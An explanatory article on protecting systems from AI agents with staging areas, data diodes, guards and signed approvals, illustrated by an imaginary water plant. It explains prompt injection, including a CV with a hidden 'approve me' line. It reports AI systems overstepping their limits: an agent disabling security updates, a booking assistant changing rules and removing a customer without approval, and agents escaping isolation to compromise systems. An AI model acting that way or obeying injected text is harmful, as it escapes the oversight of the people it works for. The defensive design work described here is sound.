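# Staging areas and one-way data transfer between AI agents and protected systems

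## What are these boundaries, and why place one between an agent and a protected system?

A staging area is a place between two computer systems where a file is held until a check either releases it to the other side or rejects it. It is one of several ways to move data between systems without giving either one a live connection to the other. Defence networks and industrial plants used these methods long before AI agents existed. They are now also useful for agents, which often need to get data from a system that must not be exposed to them, or to return finished work to one.

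An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, reading data and acting on the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model sends it a list of messages. The model replies with a request to run a tool, such as one that opens a file, and the software runs the tool and adds the output to the list. The model reads the whole list again before its next step. The protected system is the one whose secrets, correctness or physical safety the boundary is meant to guard.

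The example throughout is an imaginary water plant. The plant exports its past sensor readings to an agent, which looks for ways to pump the same water with less electricity and returns its proposed pump settings as a file. This setup is plausible. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, places language models mostly in a company's business networks, potentially working on exported plant data. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, and it is the protected system at the water plant.

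### The parts of a boundary

A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy and one level of trust. The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, counts the SECRET networks of two organisations as two domains, although both have the same classification, because each organisation sets its own policy. The plant's control network is one domain and the agent's working environment is another.

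The most familiar barriers are firewalls and sandboxes. A firewall sits on a live connection and passes or drops traffic by rule, usually based on its address and type. Once it allows a connection, it normally lets replies back through. A sandbox limits which files, commands and network addresses a running program can reach.

An air gap removes the connection between two systems. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a standard wording under which the systems have no physical connection and people move data between them only by hand. (The mailing-list discussion was about adding "or wirelessly".) A firewall leaves the systems connected and filters the traffic between them, and a sandbox often runs on the same machine as the resources it protects. An air gap avoids both weaknesses, but people still carry data across it on USB sticks, which can also carry harmful files.

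A staging area can be placed there or on a network route. Unlike a firewall, which handles traffic as it passes, a staging area holds a whole file until the check is finished, even if that takes all night. It also doesn't need to run anything, unlike a sandbox, which exists to run programs.

A one-way link uses hardware or software to let data travel in only one direction. The hardware version is a data diode, usually an optical sender with no receiver on its side. A firewall that lets a plant send readings out will normally let acknowledgements back in, but a one-way link will not. Unlike a sandbox, which restricts a particular program, a one-way link restricts the direction of data flow, whatever program is at either end.

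A guard is a component that checks content against a policy and passes or blocks it. A transfer is mediated when a third component makes that decision. A firewall rule might allow the agent's machine to send files to the plant, while a guard would open each file and check that it holds pump settings within agreed limits. The distinction is not sharp, because some firewalls also inspect content. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, suggests such firewalls for old controllers that cannot run anti-malware software. A sandbox is more clearly different from a guard because it limits what the agent does on its own side, while a guard acts only at the crossing.

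A cross-domain solution is a complete arrangement of links, guards and procedures for moving data between security domains. It is "assured", meaning that someone has tested the parts and has evidence that they work as intended. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, it blocks all flow by default, releases only selected information that conforms to a policy, and leaves no route around its checks. A firewall or a sandbox may be one part of it. The directorate also warns that a solution approved for one organisation will probably need changes before it suits another. A water company that bought a defence ministry's solution, for example, could not assume it would get the same protection.

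### What a boundary protects, and in which direction

A boundary may protect secrecy (only the right people learn the data), correctness (data and settings are as they should be, and nobody changes them without authority) or availability (the system works when people need it). Security engineers call the first two confidentiality and integrity. NIST observes that ordinary information security programmes rank the three in that order. Plants put physical safety first, then availability, then correctness, with secrecy last. Safety concerns people and equipment rather than information, but at a plant it depends on the other three, because a wrong setting or a stopped pump can hurt someone.

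Data leaving the protected system mainly puts secrecy at risk. CISA and its partners warn that engineering data, such as network diagrams and control logic, has lasting value to an attacker, and that even short-lived data, such as pressure or flow measurements, can reveal what an organisation is doing. Data entering the system is mainly a risk to correctness and availability, because a file can bring in a bad setting or malicious code.

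An export can also harm availability if it takes up too much of the plant's network. In CISA's fictional example of a generator, the operators cap data collection at 80% of bandwidth. An incoming file can also harm secrecy if it plants something that later sends data out.

The right direction for a one-way link depends on what its owner most fears. An intelligence agency that pulls public data into a secret network points the link inwards, mainly to stop secrets getting out. A plant that publishes sensor readings is more worried about commands getting in, so it points the link outwards. The water plant with an agent has a harder problem because it needs to send readings out and get settings back, and the settings must travel in the direction that an outward link is meant to block. A single one-way link cannot do both, and the return route needs its own checks.

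### Why an agent is unlike other software at a boundary

Prompt injection is text in data an agent reads that the agent obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter using a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This can happen because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it, with nothing inside the model enforcing a border between the two. The attack is "indirect" when the person who plants the text has no direct access to the AI system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced that variant and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing's chat service.

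Engineers have fixed the same fault in other technologies. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried voices and control signals together, so a whistle down the line could act as a command. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and the whistling stopped working. Databases have a similar fix, a form of query that never treats a user's input as a command. David C doubts that language models will get one. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking which text is data, makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. On this view, it is better to accept that the model is "inherently confusable" and limit what it can do when confused.

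A charting program that reads a plant's sensor history will, unless it has a bug, draw the same chart whatever the engineers' comments contain, but an agent that reads those comments may act differently because of them. Anyone who can write into the plant's records therefore has a way to influence the settings the agent later proposes. A one-way link out of the plant does not prevent this, because the planted text travels in the permitted direction. The plant also cannot rely on the agent's own software to keep the comments separate from the agent's instructions. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent programs, and all four fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

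David C relays a rule of thumb from Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. At the plant, an agent that has read a contractor's maintenance note should have no more control over the pumps than the contractor has.

### Three sources of trouble

Planted data is only one possible cause of a bad pump setting. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, also discusses agents that misinterpret what people want and agents that reach a goal through a loophole.

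An outsider can use planted data to act through the agent, but the agent can also make errors when nobody is hostile. It may confuse litres with gallons, misread an ambiguous request, or hallucinate, meaning it produces a plausible but false answer. Because of such errors, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

The remaining source is an agent that pursues its task by means nobody approved. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case, first reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could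 not undo the removal. The user got the booking but had not approved any of these actions. In a far more serious incident, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them.

Older security vocabulary only partly fits AI agents. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) distinguishes outside attacks from inside attacks, in which someone with authorised access uses it in a way that whoever granted it did not approve. The gym assistant looks much like an insider. But the glossary also defines an attack as an intentional act, which excludes errors, and a plant engineer has no way to determine whether an agent acted intentionally.

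The engineer may not need to know why an agent requested an unsafe pump speed, because a limit enforced at the plant works the same way whatever the cause. Other defences are narrower. A scanner for planted instructions finds nothing when the agent has confused its units, and clearer instructions to the agent do little against an outsider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, argues more generally that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules outside it, whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, error or a misaligned objective.

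The paper addresses two objections. The first is that better-trained models do reduce successful attacks, while outside controls take engineering effort and make the agent somewhat less useful. The paper responds that a model's behaviour can vary from run to run and shift under hostile input, so it cannot be the only safeguard. The second objection is that a capable enough agent might find a flaw in whatever confines it. The paper responds that known failures came from incomplete enforcement and do not prove containment impossible. That seems right, though designers still have the hard job of making enforcement complete. Even a fully enforced policy can allow the wrong action. For example, a pump speed within the permitted range can still be wrong when a water main has burst.

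### The two flows at the water plant

A program on the plant's side copies the readings the agent needs into a file from the plant's historian, the database that stores sensor readings over time. A guard checks that the file holds the agreed columns and nothing more, and a one-way link carries it to a staging area on the business network, where the agent collects it. This follows the pattern CISA and its partners prefer, in which the plant pushes data out through one-way transfers and "audited staging buffers" and the AI system never gets standing access to the plant.

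The return begins when the agent writes a file of proposed settings, with a pump, a speed and a start time on each line. The file goes by a separate route to a second staging area. A guard checks the file's format and whether the settings are within limits, and an operator reads the proposal and accepts or rejects it. Settings reach the controllers only after they pass the guard's checks and the operator accepts them.

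| | Export: plant to agent | Return: agent to plant |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Readings that reveal the plant's activity; diagrams and control logic, which should never be in the file | Little at stake in the settings themselves, since the plant already owns the data behind them; a harmful file could still open a way out |
| Correctness | A faithful record, free of false readings and planted text | Settings that are safe and mean what the operator takes them to mean, with nothing else in the file |
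| Availability | Enough network capacity left for control traffic; no way back in along the link | Pumps that keep running when the file is late, damaged or missing |

It is fair to question whether a plant should do this at all, because the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and drinking water is not an obvious fit. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, warns in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. The example is borderline, and not well outside the advice, because the agent only makes proposals. CISA and its partners want a human in the loop wherever AI might control equipment, and a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, so the plant has to be able to discard every file the agent sends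 and keep pumping.

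## What does a one-way link guarantee, and what does it cost?

At the water plant, a one-way link carries sensor readings out to the staging area, where the agent collects them. If that link is a data diode, the plant's side has a light source but no light detector that the business network can reach, so the hardware prevents anything on the business network from sending a signal back along the link. Without that detector, the plant also can't receive the acknowledgements that ordinary networks use to notice and replace lost data, and much of the work of running a diode goes into coping without them.

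### Inside a data diode

Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70 from two media converters, small boxes that turn electrical network signals into light and back. A fibre runs from the sending converter's transmit port to the receiving converter's receive port. No fibre runs back, and tape covers the receiving converter's unused transmit port. The sending converter won't work unless it detects light at its own receive port, so a splitter feeds some of its transmitted light back to that port.

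Ordinary programs expect a conversation, so a diode also needs a proxy, or go-between program, on each side. A file of readings would leave the plant in four steps:

1. The plant's export program opens an ordinary network connection to the first proxy. This proxy plays the part of the distant server and acknowledges each piece of data as it arrives.
2. The proxy strips away the ordinary protocol, usually TCP, and puts the contents into numbered packets of a simpler protocol, usually UDP, that needs no replies.
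3. The optical sender turns the packets into pulses of light, and the receiver at the far end turns them back into packets.
4. The second proxy puts the packets in order, looks for gaps and opens a new ordinary connection to the staging area, where it delivers the file.

*Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes a similar arrangement for SCADA systems, which operators use to supervise remote equipment. Replies from the real server stop at the second proxy, so the acknowledgement in the first step means only that the first proxy has the data. If the export program deletes its copy at that point, the readings could be permanently lost if a fault occurs further along.

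An attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall may be able to rewrite its rules and open a route in. A flaw in a diode's proxy could let the attacker take control of the proxy, but the attacker still couldn't send light back through the fibre. MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, an entry in a catalogue of defences, describes a typical use in which people can view data from a plant's safety system but can't change the system.

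### Two policies that point in opposite directions

Two security policies from the 1970s help to decide which way a diode should face. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, started from the military problem of keeping classified data from people without the right clearance. Their model led to two rules:

- **No read up.** A program may read a file only if the file is no more secret than the program's own level.
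- **No write down.** A program may write to a file only if the file is at least as secret as the program's own level.

The second rule guards against programs that someone has tampered with. Without it, such a program running at the secret level could copy a secret file to a public one. With both rules in force, if a program reads file A and writes to file B, then secrecy(A) ≤ secrecy(program) ≤ secrecy(B). Information can stay at its level or move up, but not down, whatever the program does.

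In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Ken Biba reversed these rules to protect the correctness of data. The levels now measure how trustworthy the data is. Under the strict version, a program may read only files at least as trusted as itself (no read down) and write only to files no more trusted than itself (no write up). The inequality reverses to trust(B) ≤ trust(program) ≤ trust(A), and it holds along a chain of any length, so untrusted data never reaches a trusted file. The proof assumes that the levels are assigned correctly. It also doesn't guarantee that trusted data is true, since a faulty sensor in a highly trusted system still produces wrong readings.

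A diode applies these policies to whole systems instead of individual files. If every machine on one side has the same level, the link between the sides can enforce the policy, so the machines can be ordinary computers.

| | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks systems by | How secret their data is | How far others can trust their data |
| Rules | No read up, no write down | No read down, no write up |
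| Diode points | Into the more secret system | Out of the more trusted system |
| Readings leaving the plant | Forbidden, if they are more secret than the agent's network | Allowed |
| Settings entering the plant | Allowed | Forbidden |

If the plant ranks above the agent's network in both secrecy and trust, the two policies together forbid all traffic. But secrecy and trust are separate scales. A river gauge that publishes flood warnings is highly trusted but not secret, so a diode pointing outwards satisfies both policies. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* is therefore a little too strong in concluding that it is impossible to satisfy both concerns at once and that real systems compromise.

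The water company can bring its export close to that case by deciding which columns of readings are harmless enough for the business network and lowering their secrecy level. Both policies then allow those readings to leave, but the diode plays no part in choosing them.

The return file is harder to handle because relabeling an agent's proposal doesn't make it trustworthy. A looser policy in MITRE's 1977 report fits better. It lets a trusted program read less trusted data but makes that program responsible for checking what it reads. Less trusted programs still can't change anything more trusted than they are. Under this policy, the plant's guard and operator could examine the agent's file, but the agent could not write to the controllers.

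A third version in the same report lowers a program's trust level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. This is close to the rule of thumb David C relays about dropping a language model's privileges. The report calls the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose access to files it needs and recover only by restarting. An agent would have the same problem, because a contractor's note stays in its message list once read, and the plant would need to start a fresh session to restore the agent's earlier trust level.

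### The cost of having no acknowledgements

On an ordinary connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender resends anything missing. A diode blocks those confirmations, so the sender can't detect that a packet was lost, that the receiving machine has crashed, or that it is sending too fast.

Small loss rates matter more than they might seem to. Suppose a link loses 1 packet in 10,000, and the plant exports a file of 10,000 packets, which is about 15 megabytes at a common packet size. The file is whole only if every packet arrives. If losses are independent, the chance is

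0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Nearly two files in three would have something missing, although the link delivers 99.99% of packets.

Now suppose the sender transmits every packet twice. The chance of losing both copies is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. The chance of a whole file becomes

(1 − 0.00000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.9999, or 99.99%.

Sending the file twice doubles the amount of data on the link. The method relies on packet numbers, which let the receiver fill a gap in one copy from the other. If the receiver could only accept or reject whole copies, sending two would give it an intact one only about 60% of the time.

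The calculation assumes that losing one copy of a packet doesn't make losing the other more likely. Story and den Besten found that real losses come in clusters. In their tests on Linux, 99.99% of lost packets were lost because the receiving program was too slow to empty its buffer, the memory where packets wait. An overflowing buffer drops several packets close together. In their tests on Macs, failed transfers lost up to 80 packets in a row. Two copies sent back to back could easily both be lost in such a run.

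Their own program, pydiode, therefore sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, which keeps the two copies of any packet 100 places apart. They tested it on Linux with 10,000 transfers of 125 megabytes for each setting. At full speed, 99.62% of transfers succeeded when each packet was sent once, and they took 1.21 seconds on average. When each packet was sent twice, all the transfers succeeded and the average was 2.35 seconds. Sending each packet once at half the network's nominal speed also succeeded every time and took 2.54 seconds, so slowing down worked about as well as repetition in this test. Even with 10,000 successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

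Lowering the transfer rate to fix an unreliable link can make it worse. When the receiving program used a single thread, so it couldn't save old packets while collecting new ones, only 33% of transfers succeeded at half speed, compared with more than 99% at full speed.

Another remedy is forward error correction, in which the sender adds calculated packets that the receiver can use to rebuild missing ones. With lidi, a program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, 99.29% of transfers succeeded at the default of 2% extra data. At 50% extra, all succeeded, and they took just 1.61 seconds. The drawback is the amount of software. Lidi's third-party components add more than 887,000 lines of code, while pydiode has fewer than 2,000 lines and needs only Python's standard library. The extra code matters most on a diode that points into a protected system, because the receiving software there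 handles data from the untrusted side.

How much protection a plant needs against packet loss depends on its equipment. Excluding losses from overflowing buffers, Story and den Besten measured a loss of about 1 packet in 50 million, far lower than the rate in the worked example. But they used two kinds of small computer on a short link, and *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* warns that SCADA sites are often electrically noisy. Story and den Besten also note that commercial vendors publish no reliability figures to compare with theirs.

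Repetition can't restore the missing report. Pydiode ends each transfer with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. The receiver can detect a damaged file by comparing this hash with one calculated from what arrived, but it can't request another copy. At the water plant, someone would have to phone the control room, or the plant could routinely send each day's file again the next day. The staging area should also mark missing hours so that the agent doesn't mistake a gap in the data for a period when the pumps were off.

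### Letting acknowledgements back

Defence networks faced the same problem when they moved data from a less secret system into a more secret one. Kang and Moskowitz (1993) explain in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* that such a transfer is unreliable without acknowledgements but can be insecure with them. An acknowledgement may contain no secret data, but its timing depends on what the more secret system is doing. A hostile program inside that system could vary the timing to pass information to an accomplice outside. This is a covert channel, a communication path that the designers did not intend.

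The two researchers worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and their answer was a device called the Pump, which sits between the two systems. When the less secret system sends a message, the Pump stores it in a queue and returns its own acknowledgement. Separately, it delivers the message to the secret system and waits for that system to confirm receipt. If the Pump keeps its queue in permanent storage and numbers the messages, neither side loses or duplicates a message after a crash.

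Even with the queue, the sender's waiting time can depend directly on the secret system's behaviour. If the secret system is slow and the queue fills up, the Pump can accept a new message only when the secret system removes an old one.

The Pump reduces this effect by adding a random delay to its acknowledgements. It sets the average delay to match the secret system's average response time over many recent messages. If the Pump replied faster, the queue would fill, and if it replied more slowly, both systems would waste time waiting. A single slow response barely changes a long average, and the randomness obscures that small change. The delay barely slows an honest system, because the sender has to match the receiver's pace anyway.

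Kang and Moskowitz calculate that this cuts the maximum leak to less than 1/n of that on a conventional link, where n is the number of messages the queue can hold. If a conventional link takes 10 milliseconds to handle each message, it can leak at most 100 bits per second. A Pump with room for 100 messages would lower that limit to 1 bit per second. The 1/n limit rests partly on judgement, because the paper doesn't fully analyse every way of using the timing.

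Even a leak of 1 bit per second could give away a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, though a large database would take years. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang therefore argue that capacity alone is not enough to measure the threat. The owner also has to consider how much damage a small amount of information could do.

The Pump is a poor fit for the water plant's export because its acknowledgements would travel from the business network into the plant. The main concern would be correctness, not leaked secrets. A bare acknowledgement can't carry a setting for a water pump, but the plant would need a receiver and software to process it, and that software could have flaws. Since the plant can resend old sensor readings, it seems better to accept some losses and keep the return path closed.

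### Two diodes facing opposite ways

The plant still has to receive the agent's settings. One option is to add a second diode that points inwards. Each diode enforces its own direction, but together they allow two-way communication, because data that enters through the inward diode can cause a reply to leave through the outward one.

Separate paths do have advantages. According to *Diodes* (2025), part of the government security manual from GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, a diode makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to extract information. A pair of diodes provides a second path, which leaves only the checks along each path to stop the attacker. With a single firewall, one compromise could open both directions. At the water plant, each path would have its own guard, so an attacker who took control of the inward guard could send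 in bad files, but the outward guard would still restrict what left.

Transferring files in batches also slows the exchange. If files cross once a day, an outsider can't try something, see the result and adjust within seconds. Staff also have time to look at each file. But the outsider can still adjust between batches, and if both guards pass everything, the plant has little more than a slow ordinary connection.

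The water plant has a feedback loop even without a second diode. When an operator copies in the agent's settings by hand, the pumps run differently, and the next day's readings carry the effects back to the agent. The agent needs this feedback to learn whether its proposals saved electricity, but the loop also means that the plant can't assume the agent has no influence over the exported data.

GCSB advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses a diode, since a sudden change may indicate malicious activity. This check would suit the plant's export, because a file with the same columns and number of readings should be about the same size every day. It would miss a change in content that didn't affect the file's size, so it can supplement a guard but not replace one.

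### The guarantee, and what vendors claim

A correctly built and installed data diode guarantees that no signal can travel through it from the receiving side to the sending side, whatever software runs on either side. The guarantee doesn't cover what the data contains, whether it arrives, or any other route between the two systems.

Vendors sometimes promise more. *Can AI-Enabled Malware Bypass Data Diodes?*, published by OPSWAT, which sells diodes, claims that they "eliminate entire categories of risk by design". The article describes a diode that points out of a high-security network, like the one at the water plant, and part of the claim is right for that direction. Attackers outside can't send commands through the link to malware in the plant, and the malware gets no replies that would help it adapt. More capable AI doesn't change this, because the link has no fibre that could carry data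 back in.

The article is also wrong to claim that "exfiltration attempts hit a physical dead end". The diode it describes carries data outwards, so exfiltration (getting stolen data out) could happen through it. The claim would be true of a diode pointing inwards, but that diode would let in commands and harmful files. A guard that passes only agreed columns can make theft through an outward link much harder, but that protection comes from checking content, not from the diode.

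A diode can therefore rule out all attacks that need a signal to travel against its direction, but only those attacks and only on that link. OPSWAT itself lists ways around a diode, including mobile modems, USB sticks and temporary two-way connections that staff set up "just to troubleshoot". It calls these preventable architecture problems, not failures of the diode. That distinction is fair, but a water company with a forgotten modem in its control room is still exposed.

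## How does a file move through a staging area, and who decides that it may pass?

A data diode fixes the direction in which files can travel, but not which files may pass. On the water plant's return route, that is decided in the staging area, where the agent's proposed pump settings wait. The checks are of little use if the agent still controls its file after handing it over, so much of the design concerns who can write, read and delete files at each point.

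### From submission to the log

Suppose the agent finishes Wednesday's pump settings on Tuesday evening. The file would go through these states:

1. **Submitted.** The agent saves the file in a drop folder and marks it as finished. The staging area copies it to storage that the agent can't reach.
2. **Quarantined.** The copy waits where no plant system can open it.
3. **Identified.** Software works out the file's real type from its contents, not its name, and checks that the plant expects such a file from this agent. A spreadsheet with macros stops here even if its name ends in ".csv".
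4. **Scanned.** A malware scanner examines the file, and the guard compares every line with the permitted pumps, speeds and times.
5. **Reviewed.** An operator reads the proposal.
6. **Released or refused.** A release program copies an accepted file to the plant. A refused file stays in quarantine, and the agent receives the reason.
7. **Logged.** Every step adds an entry to a log that the agent can't edit.

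Microsoft's *Airlock* describes software for secure research environments that works in much the same way. The software moves the file into separate storage at each stage instead of only changing a status label. Only the requester can access the storage for drafts. After submission, the file moves to the next storage area, and the reviewer gets a read-only link. A file that fails the scan goes to blocked storage. According to Microsoft's *Review Airlock Request*, the reviewer can open the file on a temporary virtual machine and must explain the decision. The software then deletes the machine, along with anything harmful the file left on it.

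The water plant could set its permissions as follows:

| State | Agent | Checking and release software | Operator | Who may delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Read and write | No access | No access | Agent |
| Quarantined, identified, scanned | No access | Read | No access | Nobody |
| Under review | Sees the status only | No access | Read | Nobody |
| Released | Sees the status only | Read, and copy to the plant | Read | Records staff, after a set period |
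| Refused | Sees the reason only | No access | Read | Records staff, after a set period |
| Log | No access | Add entries | Read | Records staff, after a set period |

The restriction on deletion preserves evidence. If a bad setting reaches a pump, investigators need the file that caused it. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a research environment that archives a full copy of every file that enters or leaves.

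The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) recommends that logs record who authorised a transfer, what moved, where it moved from or to, and when, why and how. It also requires staff to verify part of the log at least monthly, and all of it for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems.

### Tying the approval to the exact file

If the agent could still edit its file after the scan, the operator might approve one version and the plant receive another. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns of the same gap in software projects, where faulty code can enter by accident or an attacker can add dangerous code at the last moment. A well-meaning agent could also cause the mismatch, for example by noticing that it had confused two pumps and correcting the file after the operator had approved it.

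Locked storage prevents most of this. The file still has to travel to the plant, though, and a hash, the kind of fingerprint that pydiode uses to detect damaged files, lets the plant confirm that it received what the operator approved. Changing one digit of a pump speed gives a completely different hash. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes an everyday use in research, where software compares hashes to confirm that two statistics programs have the same data file. At the plant, the steps would be:

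1. The staging area locks the file and calculates its hash.
2. The scanner and the guard record their results next to that hash.
3. When the operator accepts the file, the staging area writes an approval containing the hash, the operator's name, the destination and the date on which the settings apply. It signs the approval with a private key that the agent doesn't have.
4. The release program checks the signature and calculates the file's hash again. It copies the file to the plant only if the new hash equals the one in the approval.

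Without the signature, anyone able to swap the file could swap the hash too. The choice of hash function also matters, because the agent writes the file and could in principle prepare two versions with the same hash, then submit the harmless one. Researchers have produced such pairs for the older function MD5, but finding one for SHA-256 would take about 2^128 attempts, which is far more than is feasible.

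The Australian directorate requires a similar procedure for exports from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. A trustworthy source, which can be an authorised person or service, reviews and signs the data. Staff validate the signature when they export the data by hand.

The approval includes a date because last month's settings still match last month's hash, and an undated approval would let them through again. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for the company's coding agent Codex, describes a comparable limit on commands. A user who overrides a refusal approves one retry of that exact action, and similar actions later need their own approval. If the guard rebuilds a file in a safer format, the hash changes, so the operator has to approve the rebuilt copy.

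### What research airlocks check

Separation of duties means that whoever prepares a transfer can't also approve it. Some of the most detailed public accounts of this come from trusted research environments, where researchers analyse sensitive records remotely and take away only tables, graphs and other results. *OpenSAFELY* describes a platform that gives researchers this kind of access to family doctors' records for more than 99% of people in England.

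Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, which Our Future Health's *Importing and Exporting Files Through the Airlock* lists as safe projects, people, data, settings and outputs. Staff ask whether the research is a proper use of the data, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether the data could identify someone, whether technical controls limit access, and whether the results could reveal anyone's identity. An airlock is a staging area where a person decides whether a file may pass. It is one of the safe settings and also where staff check the outputs.

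The framework applies to the water plant except for "safe people". A research environment can train researchers and ban those who break the rules, but an agent that passed a test last month may behave differently after reading a contractor's note. The plant therefore has to rely more on "safe settings" and "safe outputs".

Imports and exports usually have separate procedures. Genomics England, which holds patients' genetic data, has one website for requesting an import and another for downloading an approved export, according to its *How to use the Airlock application to import and export files*. The checks differ too. *What is IMPEX?*, an explainer from Logiq, which sells import and export services, points out that a file without malware can still be an unacceptable export.

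Checking an export for disclosure often means looking for small numbers. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *ReLEAF*, describe a student's request to release a table that sorted 120 pupils by how regularly they used an e-book system. The groups contained 1, 0, 10 and 109 pupils. The table left out the smallest group's test scores, but the human checker still rejected it because it revealed that a single pupil was the least active. Hiding the 1 wouldn't have helped, since anyone who knew the total could have calculated 120 − 0 − 10 − 109 = 1. The water company's export could have a similar problem. Hourly flow to a district with one factory would reveal when the factory was running, so the guard might have to merge that district's data with a neighbour's.

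At OpenSAFELY, researchers first check their own results and explain what each file shows. Two trained checkers then grade each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and both must approve it before release, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). Under OpenSAFELY's *Workflow and permissions*, researchers can't add, change or withdraw a file after submitting unless the checkers return the request, and updating a file cancels its earlier reviews. Checkers can't approve files in their own requests. Mistakes are common even with training, and OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 20% of rejected outputs to badly hidden low counts.

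In published figures, requests spend much longer waiting for a checker than being checked. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Checkers answered 91% within seven days and 49% within two. Of the 75 requests they timed, about 55% took less than 10 minutes to check and about 95% took less than 30. Genomics England allows up to seven working days and sometimes needs ten, according to its *How we process your application to import and export data*. Harder cases go to a committee of six, at least two of whom must approve.

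The research platform of UK Biobank, a health study, had controls against downloading individual records, but nobody screened the results that researchers downloaded, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). In April 2026, UK Biobank discovered three listings on a Chinese shopping site that offered its participants' data, with names and other direct identifiers removed. In two of the cases, an unregistered person had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It closed the platform until it could introduce a check on downloaded results, probably manual at first, with an automated system planned for early 2027.

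The committee seems too optimistic in expecting that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once a check exists. The people involved had modified the data before exporting it, and a checker can miss records in an unfamiliar form. Some outputs are also hard for anyone to read. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that checking trained AI models before release is a recent practice, whereas checking statistical results is well established.

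### Holding an agent's work until someone accepts it

Coding agents already work under similar restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can usually write only to its current workspace. It also has a read-only mode. The water company could put the sensor readings in a read-only folder, so that its agent can't alter the evidence for its own proposal. The agent would also get one empty folder for its output, and the staging area would collect files only from there.

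With code, the output is often a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. A pull request presents a patch for people to discuss, test and either merge into the project or reject. When a user asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to change an existing pull request, Copilot puts its changes in a new one, and the original stays as it was until someone merges those changes (GitHub, 2025). In repositories that require approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the work doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Otherwise a developer could have the agent write a change and then approve it without anyone else reviewing it.

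A patch would also help the plant's operator. If only 3 of 48 lines differ from yesterday's settings, the operator can concentrate on those 3, but still needs the whole schedule because small daily changes can add up to a large one.

Unlike pump settings, an agent's code has to be run to be tested, possibly with access to passwords and other secrets, before anyone has accepted it. GitHub therefore holds these automated runs until a person approves them. But a setting introduced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) removes this step, because waiting slows down the work. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) goes further by letting administrators count an AI review as one of the required approvals. This option is off by default, and new changes cancel the AI's approval just as they cancel a person's. Both settings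 ease a shortage of reviewers' time, which becomes severe as agents produce more code.

### Two thousand files a day

Suppose a company's agents produce 2,000 files a day and a person spends five minutes on each:

2,000 × 5 = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

167 ÷ 8 ≈ 21 full-time reviewers.

This assumes eight hours of uninterrupted reading a day and one reviewer per file. With six hours of reading a day and two reviewers per file, as at OpenSAFELY, the company would need 56 reviewers. Five minutes per file is a reasonable guess. OpenSAFELY's figures suggest that each checker spends roughly two minutes on a file, or four for the pair. But OpenSAFELY handles far fewer files. It received a little over 40 requests a month in late 2022, or around 200 files if each request was the median size. These agents would produce that many in under two and a half hours.

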